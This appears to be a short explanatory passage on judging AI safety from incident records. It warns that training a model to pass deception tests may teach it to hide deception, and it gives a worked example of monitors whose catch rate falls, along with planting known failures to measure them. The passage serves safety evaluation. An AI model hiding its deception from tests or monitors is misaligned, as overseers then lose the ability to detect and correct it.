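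Incident records are more useful for finding weak safeguards, as they are at nuclear plants, but a falling number of incidents may be misleading. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tire on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the trunk. Developers can test whether a model deceives them, but training it to pass those tests may teach it to hide the deception instead of stopping, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

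A developer might find 40 incidents one year and 10 the next. If its monitors caught 80 percent of incidents in the first year and 20 percent in the second, there were 50 incidents in each year. To tell whether incidents had become rarer or just better hidden, the developer would have to plant known failures and count how many its monitors catch.
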